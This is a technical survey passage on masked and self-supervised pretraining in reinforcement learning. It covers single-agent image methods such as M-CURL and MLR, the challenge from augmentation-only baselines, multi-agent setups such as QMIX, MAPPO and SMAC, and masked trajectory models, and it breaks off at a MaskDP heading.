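# Masked and Generative Self-Supervised Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning Beyond Single-Agent Vision

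## Background: masking, representations and learning in teams

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets taken from the data itself, without rewards or human labels. Masked training hides part of each input, and the network learns to predict the hidden part. The method became common in language models and then in image recognition. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it later, at first mostly for single agents acting from images, and then for robots with touch sensors and teams of cooperating agents.

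### Reinforcement learning and its thin signal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which comprises everything that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may cover the whole state or only a part of it, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$, a single number. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks actions, normally a probability distribution over them. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

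$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Many algorithms also learn a value function $V(s)$, the expected return from a state, or an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ there.

An observation often leaves out information that matters to the agent's decision, which is called partial observability. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory, either with a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of past observations or by stacking the last few observations together.

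The agent's encoder $\phi$ turns the observation into a vector $x_t = \phi(o_t)$, called the representation, which the policy takes as input. In plain end-to-end reinforcement learning, the encoder learns only from reward, which provides little information. An image of 84 by 84 pixels contains about 7,000 numbers, while the reward that comes with it is one number, very often zero. Suppose a robot earns a point only when it opens a drawer. Every attempt before the first success has the same return, so the rewards don't distinguish a near miss from random movement or provide any information about what a drawer looks like. When a reward does arrive, it also depends on many earlier actions and on a policy that is changing.

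Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that as environments grow more complex, end-to-end methods become less data-efficient and generalise worse, even to minor changes in the environment. Self-supervised learning adds a target that is available at every step, whether or not the agent receives a reward, and that can be as large as the observation. This extra signal may not be relevant to the task, and much of the disagreement over methods is about whether it is.

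### Masked autoencoding, step by step

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the compressed form. A masked autoencoder receives only part of the input and learns to reconstruct the hidden part. The standard version for images comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. On a toy image of 16 patches it works like this:

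1. Cut the image into a 4 × 4 grid of non-overlapping patches.
2. Pick 12 of the 16 at random (75%) and remove them.
3. Feed the 4 remaining patches to the encoder, a transformer, together with a code for each patch's position. The encoder outputs 4 vectors.
4. Fill the 12 gaps with copies of one learned vector, the mask token, and add position codes again. Without those codes the 12 copies would be indistinguishable.
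5. Pass all 16 vectors to a small decoder, which outputs pixel values for every patch.
6. Compare the output with the true pixels on the 12 hidden patches only, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

With $M$ for the set of hidden patches, $x_j$ for the true pixels of patch $j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ for the decoder's guess, the loss is (up to a constant for the number of pixels)

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert^2 .$$

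Here $|M| = 12$. If each patch were a single grey value, and the decoder were off by 0.2 on six hidden patches and exactly right on the other six, the loss would be $6 \times 0.04 / 12 = 0.02$. The 4 visible patches contribute nothing, however badly the decoder reconstructs them. After training, the decoder is discarded and the encoder processes complete images.

Some of these choices matter more than others. When He and colleagues also fed mask tokens to the encoder, accuracy on the ImageNet recognition benchmark fell from 73.5% to 59.6% under linear probing, which trains one linear layer on top of a frozen encoder. They attribute this to the encoder training on inputs full of mask tokens, which never occur in real images. Computing the loss on all patches lowered accuracy by only about half a point. The masking ratio made a large difference to the frozen encoder, but when they then trained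 the whole network on the recognition task, any ratio from 40% to 80% worked well. The choice of ratio therefore need not matter much if the encoder continues to learn.

Images tolerate heavy masking because they are redundant. A model can fill in a single missing patch of sky from its neighbours without any grasp of what the picture shows, but not when most of the image is hidden. Words are harder to guess from their neighbours, and BERT, the best-known masked language model, hides about 15% of them. That figure is more a convention than an optimum. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that masking 40% worked better than 15% for models of BERT's large size. There is little reason to expect these masking rates to carry over to joint angles or the positions of teammates.

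### Three kinds of objective

Masking hides part of the network's input, and the output the network is trained to produce is chosen separately. Here $o$ is an observation, $\tilde{o}$ is the same observation with parts hidden, and $\phi$ is the encoder.

A generative objective asks for the missing data, or for a probability distribution over it. With a decoder $g$, the simplest form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \lVert g(\phi(\tilde{o})) - o \rVert^2 ,$$

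and the masked autoencoder is the case that counts errors only on the hidden entries. The target can also be a future observation.

A contrastive objective asks the network to pick the matching item out of a set. Let $z = \phi(\tilde{o})$, let $z^+$ be the encoding of a matching item (the full observation, say, or another view of it), and let $z_i^-$ be encodings of unrelated observations. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

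$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z, z^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(z, z^+)} + \sum_i e^{\text{sim}(z, z_i^-)}} ,$$

where sim is a similarity score such as the dot product.

Latent prediction asks for the encoded form of the missing or future data instead of the data itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}} = \lVert q(\phi(\tilde{o})) - \text{sg}[\bar{\phi}(o)] \rVert^2 .$$

Here $q$ is a small predictor network, $\bar{\phi}$ is typically a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training does not adjust the target.

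Reconstruction rewards the network for every detail it gets right, relevant or not, so a flickering background can take up capacity needed to represent a small, important object. In contrastive learning, the network learns little if the non-matching examples are too easy, and examples that are too hard interfere with learning. Echchahed and Castro add that contrastive learning needs large batches. Latent prediction can ignore unpredictable detail, but it has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector and the loss drops to zero. The stop-gradient, the slow copy and the predictor are meant to prevent collapse; some methods instead add a penalty that keeps the vectors varied. All three kinds of loss appear among methods with "masked" in their names, so the name is a poor guide to what the network learns to produce.

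### Pretraining, auxiliary loss, world model

Any of these losses can enter reinforcement learning at different points, and papers are often loose about which point they mean.

In pretraining, researchers first train the network with a self-supervised or imitation objective on data such as recorded play, demonstrations or random exploration. They then start reinforcement learning from the pretrained network, and may freeze the encoder or keep training it. One round of pretraining can serve many tasks if the data is varied enough to cover them.

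An auxiliary loss runs at the same time as the policy's own training. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}$ the self-supervised one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. There is no earlier phase, and usually no separate dataset, since both losses draw on the agent's own experience. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, and as Echchahed and Castro point out, no theory guarantees that the added task helps the main one.

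A world model is a learned model of how observations and rewards follow from actions, roughly $p(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$. The agent plans with it or trains its policy on experience the model generates, so the model's predictions affect the agent's behavior directly as well as shaping an encoder. If the model predicts a reward that the real environment would never give, the policy learns to seek it.

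These distinctions affect how to interpret results. A pretrained agent's learning curve starts at zero environment steps even if its encoder has already trained on millions of recorded steps. An agent with an auxiliary loss may learn faster than its baseline, but this doesn't show whether its representation would help on a second task.

### Teams that observe different things

With several agents, some information is missing even when nothing is masked. The standard model for this setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it with nine parts. There is a set of agents, $\mathbb{I}$, and a set of states, $\mathbb{S}$. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions, $\mathbb{A}_i$, and a set of possible observations, $\mathbb{O}_i$. The function $T$ gives the probability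 of each next state after a joint action (one action per agent), $O$ gives the probability of each joint observation, and $R$ gives the reward. The other two parts are the number of steps, $\mathcal{H}$, and the discount factor, $\gamma$.

At every step all agents act at once, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the whole team receives one shared reward. Since no agent observes the state directly, each bases its choice on its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. The joint policy is a product,

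$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in \mathbb{I}} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) ,$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action and $\mathbf{h}$ the set of all histories. The product form expresses the constraint: an agent cannot condition its action on what a teammate has observed, except through traces in its own history.

This makes the problem much harder than the single-agent one. By Amato's rough count, an agent has $|\mathbb{A}_i|^{|\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}}}$ deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and three steps, that is $2^8 = 256$ policies per agent, or 65,536 for a pair. With four steps, the pair has over four billion. The reward is also less informative, because several agents learn from a single number that doesn't indicate whose action earned it. Each agent's teammates are learning too, so its environment keeps changing.

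The usual response is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. During execution, each agent acts only on its own information. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and applies the term to any method that trains with information unavailable during execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats CTDE as a design principle that covers many algorithms.

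Under CTDE, the simulator provides the full state during training, so the parts an agent cannot observe can serve as self-supervised training targets. *MA2RL* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats an agent's observation as the state with some entities masked out. An entity is a single object, such as an ally or an enemy, described by its own group of numbers. The experimenter fixes the masking ratio for text or images, at 15% or 75%, but in a team the ratio depends on which entities are in range and changes from step to step.

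### QMIX and MAPPO

Most self-supervised methods for teams are additions to an existing CTDE algorithm, and two of those algorithms come up again and again.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learns action values. Each agent has a network for its own value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and a mixing network combines these into a team value $Q_{tot}$, which training fits to the shared reward plus the discounted team value at the next step. The mixing weights depend on the true state but are never negative, so that

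$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i .$$

Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's, so the agents maximise $Q_{tot}$ when each picks its own highest-valued action. The mixing network is therefore unnecessary after training. However, no monotonic mixture can represent the payoffs of a game in which each agent's better choice depends on what another does at the same moment. For example, suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 if they differ.

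MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used single-agent algorithm, to teams. It trains the policies directly, and its value function takes global information as input but plays no part in execution. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage $A$, how much better things went than the value function predicted, and then maximises

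$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)} .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely does not improve the objective. This discourages large, sudden policy changes, which matters when teammates are adapting to one another. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the variant in which the value function, like the policy, receives only local observations.

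Neither MAPPO nor QMIX is always stronger. On one hard StarCraft scenario, 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues measured a median win rate of 88.3% for a version of MAPPO and 9.4% for QMIX. But Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that QMIX generally did better on a newer set of StarCraft battles. A self-supervised loss has far more room to improve results where its base algorithm is weak, so it helps to check which base algorithm a method uses and on which scenario.

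### The test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II that leaves out the rest of the game, such as building an economy. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. An agent can move, stop, attack a particular enemy or do nothing. According to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent by default sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot within a radius of 6. For each unit in sight, it observes features such as distance, relative position, health, shield and type. In the setup of *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), the agents share a reward equal to the damage done to the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Papers usually report the win rate over a set of test battles.

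Scenario names usually give the two armies. In 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers face five zealots, and the stalkers must keep retreating while they shoot. In corridor, six zealots must block a narrow passage against twenty-four zerglings. Teams range from 2 to 27 agents. Each scenario has one attack action per enemy and one block of observations per unit, so input and output sizes change between scenarios, and an ordinary network trained on one cannot run on another.

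SMACv2 makes the battles less predictable, after Ellis and colleagues found that policies given only the time step and the agent's identity could win many SMAC scenarios. It randomizes each team's unit types and the starting positions, with the two sides either mirroring each other across the map or the enemy surrounding the allies. It replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with ones based on the real game's values for each unit type. Each of the game's three races has battles of 5, 10 or 20 units a side, and uneven battles of 10 against 11 and 20 against 23.

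The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is much simpler: small discs move about a flat square. In its Spread task, the agents must together cover all the landmarks. In Comm, a speaker that knows the target must direct a listener to it, and in Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target. Google Research Football simulates football. Team papers mostly use its short "academy" drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, and report how often the attackers score. In the version Yu and colleagues used, every agent observes the full state, so a masked model has nothing hidden to infer unless researchers remove information from the observations. Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents, whose actions are continuous rather than chosen from a short list as in SMAC.

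### Measuring success

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Asymptotic performance is the level an agent reaches once further training no longer improves it, which is hard to establish with a fixed number of steps. Transfer means using what a network learned on one task to perform better or learn faster on another. Zero-shot transfer is transfer without training on the new task, as when agents trained in battles of five against six are tested in battles of eight against nine.

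An improvement on one of these measures doesn't necessarily bring an improvement on another. If one team reaches a 95% win rate after two million steps, another reaches it after five million, and neither improves further, the first team has better sample efficiency but the same asymptotic performance. Neither result measures how well the teams would do against a larger army.

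## Masked images with a single agent: M-CURL and MLR

Masked training in reinforcement learning began with single agents that act from images. Two early methods, M-CURL (2020) and Mask-based Latent Reconstruction, or MLR (2022), hide part of a short stretch of the agent's past experience and train the encoder to recover what is missing. This serves as an auxiliary loss during policy training. Neither method trains the network to produce pixels.

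Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run or a cart swing up a pole, each scored from 0 to 1,000. The Atari benchmark has 26 old video games. Researchers usually stop training deliberately early, after 100,000 or 500,000 environment steps on the Control Suite and after 100,000 decisions on Atari (under two hours of play at four frames per decision). These scores therefore mostly measure sample efficiency.

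### M-CURL: hiding whole time steps

M-CURL builds on CURL, a contrastive method that treats inputs one at a time. CURL crops the same image in two random ways and trains the encoder to match the two crops to each other and not to crops of other images. This ignores the fact that consecutive frames are closely related. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Masked Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a good encoder should also retain information about earlier inputs and help to predict later ones. One update of their auxiliary loss works like this:

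1. Draw $T$ consecutive inputs from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. Each input is a stack of three or four frames.
2. Select each input for masking with probability 0.5 (0.6 on two of the tasks). Following BERT's recipe, replace a selected input with zeros 80% of the time and with a random input from the buffer 10% of the time, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Encode all $T$ inputs with the agent's convolutional encoder, and pass the resulting vectors through a two-layer Transformer. The Transformer can use the steps before and after a masked position to fill it in. Call its outputs $q_1, \dots, q_T$.
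4. Encode the original, unmasked inputs with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which gives $k_1, \dots, k_T$.
5. Train the encoder and the Transformer so that each $q_i$ at a masked position picks out its own $k_i$.

The loss is InfoNCE again, summed over the set $M$ of selected positions, with a constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply it separates similar items:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}} = \sum_{i \in M} -\log p_i , \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_i / \tau}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{q_i \cdot k_t / \tau}} .$$

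The wrong answers here are the other time steps of the same sequence. In a sequence of 16, a network that couldn't tell the steps apart would have a loss of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ at each masked position. A static background is no help in doing better, because it is the same at every step, so the encoder has to represent what changes. After training, the agent acts from the convolutional encoder alone and no longer needs the Transformer. (MA2CL later carried the idea over to teams by masking whole agents.)

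On 16 Control Suite tasks, with five training runs each, M-CURL scored above CURL on 14 and slightly below it on two. On four tasks it also beat an agent that received the true positions and velocities instead of images, whose scores Zhu and colleagues had treated as an approximate upper bound. On Atari, M-CURL scored above CURL in 21 of 26 games. Its median human-normalised score, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player 100%, was 24.2%, compared with 17.5% for CURL. M-CURL still played poorly, averaging −16.8 in Pong, for example, where the worst possible score is −21.

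Consecutive inputs alone don't explain the gain. When Zhu and colleagues gave CURL consecutive inputs without masking, it did worse than ordinary CURL. Adding a second Transformer on the side that produces the targets also hurt. They guess that when the targets come straight from the convolutional encoder, the encoder itself, which is the only part the policy uses, has to capture relations over time. On the one task where they varied the masking probability, 0.5 was best at 500,000 steps, but every value from 0.1 to 0.9 beat CURL.

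The main weakness is that Zhu and colleagues compared M-CURL with only one other image-based method, CURL, on the Control Suite, which they attributed to limited computing power.

### MLR: hiding blocks of space and time

M-CURL blanks out entire time steps, so its encoder never has to infer one part of an image from another. *Mask-based Latent Reconstruction for Reinforcement Learning* (MLR; Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead hides blocks that span both space and time. On Atari, MLR divides 16 consecutive observations of 84 by 84 pixels into $7 \times 7 \times 2 = 98$ cubes, each 12 by 12 pixels and 8 time steps long, and blanks out a random half. Since each hole lasts eight steps, the network usually can't fill it by copying the same patch from the previous frame.

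The encoder turns each damaged observation into a vector. A two-layer Transformer receives these 16 vectors, interleaved with the 16 actions the agent took, and predicts the vectors that the complete images would give. A slow copy of the encoder supplies the targets. Writing $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}_i$ for the target, both after some small extra layers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLR}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\hat{y}_i \cdot \bar{y}_i}{\lVert \hat{y}_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{y}_i \rVert} , \qquad K = 16 .$$

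Each term in the sum is the cosine of the angle between prediction and target. If 12 of 16 predictions pointed in the same direction as their targets and the other four were at right angles to theirs, the loss would be $1 - 12/16 = 0.25$. The method predicts latent vectors, despite the word "reconstruction" in its name.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons for predicting latent vectors instead of pixels. The first is the general objection that reconstruction makes the network reproduce distracting detail. The second is that a latent loss acts directly on the representation that the policy uses. Their ablation supports the choice, though not necessarily the first reason. On six Control Suite tasks at 100,000 steps, with five runs each, the mean score was 613.7 without any auxiliary loss, 647.2 when the network predicted the missing pixels, and 767.3 when it predicted latent vectors.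 On Cheetah Run, predicting pixels was worse than using no auxiliary loss (346 against 438). The standard Control Suite has plain, static backgrounds, so I would not expect distraction to account for all of the gap between pixel and latent prediction.

The shape of the mask mattered too. Hiding patches independently in each frame gave a mean of 727.3, and hiding entire frames, as M-CURL does, gave 688.5. Separate patches beat the cubes on Finger Spin, and entire frames beat them on Cartpole Swingup, where the objects move a lot. Without the actions as input, the mean fell to 694.2, presumably because the same images can lead to different futures depending on what the agent does. Using eight Transformer layers instead of two lowered the mean to 728.3, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder should do most of the predicting.

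The main results, from ten runs per task, show how much the benefit depends on when training stops:

| Mean score on six Control Suite tasks | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (same agent and augmentation, no MLR loss) | 616.8 | 856.3 |
| MLR | 772.8 | 896.5 |
| Difference | 156.0 | 40.2 |

Most of MLR's lead disappears by 500,000 steps, as expected of a method that mainly speeds up learning. The lead shrinks partly because several of these tasks are nearly solved by then. On two harder tasks, where Yu, Zhang and colleagues made only three runs each, MLR was still well ahead at 500,000 steps, scoring 844 against 669 on Reacher Hard and 576 against 466 on Walker Run. Neither agent had clearly stopped improving, so we can't tell from these results whether MLR reaches a higher final level or the same level sooner.

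On Atari, MLR raised the interquartile mean (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarter of runs) from 0.292 to 0.432 of human level. The gains were large in games with a steady viewpoint, such as Qbert, where the score rose from 554 to 3,410. In Crazy Climber, where the view changes quickly, the score fell. Yu, Zhang and colleagues think neighbouring regions and frames are too weakly related in such games for the network to infer one from another. MLR also roughly doubled training time, from 4.0 to 8.2 hours, but the trained agent runs as fast as the baseline.

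### Masked features in a world model

The same year brought a version that does reconstruct the image. Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, mask convolutional features instead of raw pixels, and use the resulting encoder inside a world model. With $z^{m}$ for the features that remain after masking, the visual loss on an observation $o$ and reward $r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = -\ln p(o \mid z^{m}) - \ln p(r \mid z^{m}) .$$

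The autoencoder therefore has to predict the reward as well as the complete image. This means the objective isn't purely self-supervised, but predicting the reward encourages the encoder to keep small details that matter to the task.

A separate dynamics model takes the encoder's unmasked features and learns how they and the rewards depend on actions. The policy then trains on sequences that the dynamics model generates. Throughout training, the agent keeps gathering experience while the autoencoder, the dynamics model and the policy each take a training step in every loop. Only the autoencoder receives masked input, and only the visual loss updates its weights. In MLR, the reward-driven loss and the masked loss both update the same encoder, so MLR's poor result with pixel targets may not apply here. It is also unsettled where the mask should go. Yu, Zhang and colleagues got a mean of 727.2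 when they masked convolutional features in MLR, compared with 767.3 when they masked pixels.

### The challenge from image augmentation

M-CURL and MLR also use image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, typically by cropping them or shifting them a few pixels. A shifted picture of a cheetah shows the same situation, so the agent should assign it the same value. Augmentation needs no extra network or loss, which raises the question of how much of the self-supervised methods' success comes from it.

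In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-supervised losses improve on image augmentation alone. They replaced the contrastive loss in CURL's agent with other losses, keeping the data, random crops and policy network the same. The 19 variants included contrastive losses, latent prediction, image reconstruction, and predicting how far an image had been rotated, actions, rewards or next states. They compared these variants with the same agent trained with random crops and no self-supervised loss, and with two other methods that rely on augmentation alone: RAD, which mostly uses random shifts, and DrQ, which averages its value estimates over two altered copies of each image.

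They trained each agent for 100,000 steps on six Control Suite tasks, with ten runs per task, and combined the results into a relative score:

$$S_A = \sum_{e} \frac{\text{score}_{A,e} - \text{mean}_e}{\text{std}_e} ,$$

where the mean and standard deviation for task $e$ are taken over all the agents tested. A score of zero is thus average for the group.

| Agent | Added to the basic agent | Relative score |
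|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Nothing | −8.87 |
| Masked autoencoder | Crops, reconstruction of hidden patches | −1.64 |
| Autoencoder | Crops, reconstruction of the full image | 0.57 |
| Control | Crops only | 0.99 |
| CURL | Crops, contrastive loss | 1.13 |
| DINO | Crops, matching the outputs of a slow copy of the encoder | 3.96 |
| RAD | Augmentation only | 5.31 |
| Best searched combination | Searched crop sizes, weighted mix of six losses | 5.50 |
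| DrQ | Augmentation only | 6.03 |

Eleven of the 19 variants scored below the control, and none matched the scores of RAD or DrQ. Augmentation alone accounted for most of the difference in score between the worst and best agents. Making the crops milder lowered the control's score from 0.99 to 0.16.

A single loss might not be enough, so Li and colleagues also searched for the best mixture of losses. They used particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidate settings moves toward the best ones found so far. Each candidate consisted of weights for six losses and two crop sizes, and its fitness was the score of agents trained with those settings. The first search used 50 candidates, 15 generations and five runs per candidate, or about 3,750 training runs, all on Cheetah Run. The resulting mixture scored 4.57 across the six tasks. A later search optimised for all six tasks at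 once and reached 5.50, slightly above RAD but below DrQ. This comparison favoured the searched mixture, because the search had used the same tasks on which Li and colleagues then compared the agents. The preferred losses also changed from one search to the next, so there was no sign of a mixture that works well in general.

Augmentation didn't always help either. On seven Atari games, adding it to the basic agent made the results worse overall, and the agent with a plain autoencoder loss did best. But when a real robot arm had to reach for a cube, agents learned nothing useful without augmentation, and simple random crops beat CURL, DrQ and the searched mixture.

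Li and colleagues tested neither M-CURL nor MLR. Their masked autoencoder hid half of the 4 × 4 pixel patches in single images, so it had no sequence to draw on, and it predicted pixels, the kind of target that did poorly in MLR's ablation. M-CURL is still vulnerable to their criticism, because its evidence on the Control Suite is a lead over CURL, and CURL barely beat the control. The evidence for MLR is stronger. Its baseline already included random crops and changes of brightness, so the 156-point gain at 100,000 steps is a gain over augmentation. Its mean of 772.8 was also above the 688.3 that Yu, Zhang and colleagues list for DrQ. I think most self-supervised losses of the time added little to good augmentation on these tasks, and MLR was probably an exception.

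### Pretraining instead of an auxiliary loss

Both 2022 papers also tried pretraining on a small scale. Yu, Zhang and colleagues pretrained an encoder with the MLR loss on 100,000 recorded steps and then began reinforcement learning. The pretrained agent scored 862 on Reacher Easy, compared with 557 without pretraining and 875 with MLR as an auxiliary loss. On Cheetah Run, the corresponding scores were 468, 438 and 495. Despite the extra data, pretraining did slightly worse than the auxiliary loss, though the comparison covers only two tasks. Their explanation is that the agent visits different states as its policy improves, and those states are missing from the pretraining data.

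Li and colleagues compared 100,000 steps of pretraining followed by 100,000 of reinforcement learning with 200,000 steps of joint training, so that both used the same amount of data. Joint training usually worked better, except with the plain autoencoder, which did better with pretraining on four of the six tasks. But an agent trained for the same 200,000 steps with random crops and no self-supervised loss matched or beat the pretrained autoencoder on all six. When the recorded data comes from the same task, using the pretraining steps for ordinary reinforcement learning instead appears to be at least as useful.

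The case for pretraining is stronger when the agent faces unfamiliar scenes, which neither experiment tested. Large studies have since tested this with visual encoders pretrained before reward learning. In *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested it with drones, training an encoder on recorded flights with a masked contrastive loss almost identical to M-CURL's. They then froze the encoder and trained a navigation policy on top of it in a simulated room full of identical boxes. Without further training, they tested the policy in three other simulated environments, for 200 flights in each.

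| Success rate in unseen scenes | Furniture | Irregular barriers | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining with a teacher | 91.5% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| CURL, also pretrained and frozen | 72.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| PPO, trained end to end | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |

On a real drone, with 20 flights per condition, their policy succeeded 70% of the time in a normal room and 55% of the time when someone switched the lights on and off during the flight. CURL's success rates in the same conditions were 45% and 0%.

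These differences are much larger than any on the Control Suite, but the agents differ in more than masking. The "teacher" is a second policy with access to depth images and the positions of all obstacles, and the drone's policy learns partly by imitating it early in training. CURL had no teacher. When Zhang and colleagues removed the teacher, performance fell only slightly among the furniture but sharply in the other two scenes. The encoder clearly contributes too, because their agent without the teacher still did better than a rival that had the teacher but learned its encoder end to end. But that comparison supports pretraining in general and doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

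The same experiments repeated two of M-CURL's ablations, with similar results. Giving CURL consecutive frames without masking made it worse, and at high frame rates the encoder sometimes collapsed. Adding a second Transformer on the target side also hurt performance. The masking probability mattered far more than it had for M-CURL. A value of 0.5 was best, while 0.7 and 0.9 gave worse results than CURL. The encoder here was frozen, so this fits the pattern that He and colleagues found with still images.

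Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with DrQ or RAD. Masked pretraining can evidently produce an encoder that works in unfamiliar scenes, but nobody has shown in this setting that it works better than training a policy with well-chosen augmentation.

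## Masked sequences of states and actions: MaskDP, RePreM and MTM

M-CURL and MLR use masked prediction as an auxiliary loss, and after training they keep the image encoder but discard the Transformer that made the predictions. From 2022, several groups kept the Transformer too. They pretrained it on recorded behaviour with some of the states and actions hidden, then used it to choose actions, predict outcomes or plan.

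### From image patches to time steps

A recorded trajectory alternates between states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. Each state and each action becomes a token, in the role that a patch has in an image, with a code for its position in time. A Transformer receives the visible tokens and reconstructs the trajectory. In the notation of *Learning Versatile Skills with Curriculum Masking* (2024), training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that give

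$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\big(s_t, a_t \mid \text{masked}(\tau)\big) .$$

The Transformer is bidirectional, so it can use tokens on both sides of a gap, whereas a GPT-style model is causal and uses only earlier tokens.

Suppose a cart moves along a track. Its state is its position, and its action is a move of −1, 0 or +1. In one five-step recording the cart passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every action is +1. That makes ten tokens, and the choice of which to hide determines what the trained model does:

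| Use | What the model receives | Output to read off |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $s_1\ a_1\ s_2\ a_2\ s_3\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_$ | $a_3$, the recorded agent's likely next action |
| Forward dynamics | $s_1\ a_1\ s_2\ a_2\ s_3\ a_3\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_$ | $s_4$, the result of the action |
| Inverse dynamics | $\_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ s_3\ \_\ s_4\ \_\ \_\ \_$ | $a_3$, the action that links two states |
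| Goal reaching | $s_1\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ \_\ s_5\ \_$ | $a_1$ to $a_4$, a plan |

With the forward mask, position 2 and a move of +1 should give position 3. With the inverse mask, positions 2 and 3 should give +1, and with the goal mask, positions 0 and 4 should give four moves of +1. These answers follow from how the cart works, but the behaviour-cloning answer depends on who drove the cart in the recordings, and if the drivers were careless, the model will imitate them. One remedy, return-conditioned behaviour cloning, is to add a token for the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. The user fills in a high value, and the model outputs actions that went with high returns in the data.

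Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022) worked out this correspondence systematically in *Uni[MASK]*. They drew a masking probability at random between 0 and 1 for each trajectory and hid each state and action with that probability. Ten tokens allow 1,024 masks, and under this scheme the exact goal-reaching mask in the table would turn up about once in 495 samples. The model therefore has to generalise from one mask to another, and in a small grid world it did. One network imitated the recorded agent, headed for new goals, passed through chosen waypoints and reconstructed a likely past from a final state. It had a lower prediction error than specialised models on half the tasks before fine-tuning, and on every task except behaviour cloning afterwards.

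This versatility came with lower performance in a harder, partially observable maze. The network trained on random masks earned a mean reward of 2.19 when used for imitation, compared with 2.66 for a model trained only to imitate. Fine-tuning raised the first network's mean reward to 2.67.

### MaskDP: a range of masking ratios

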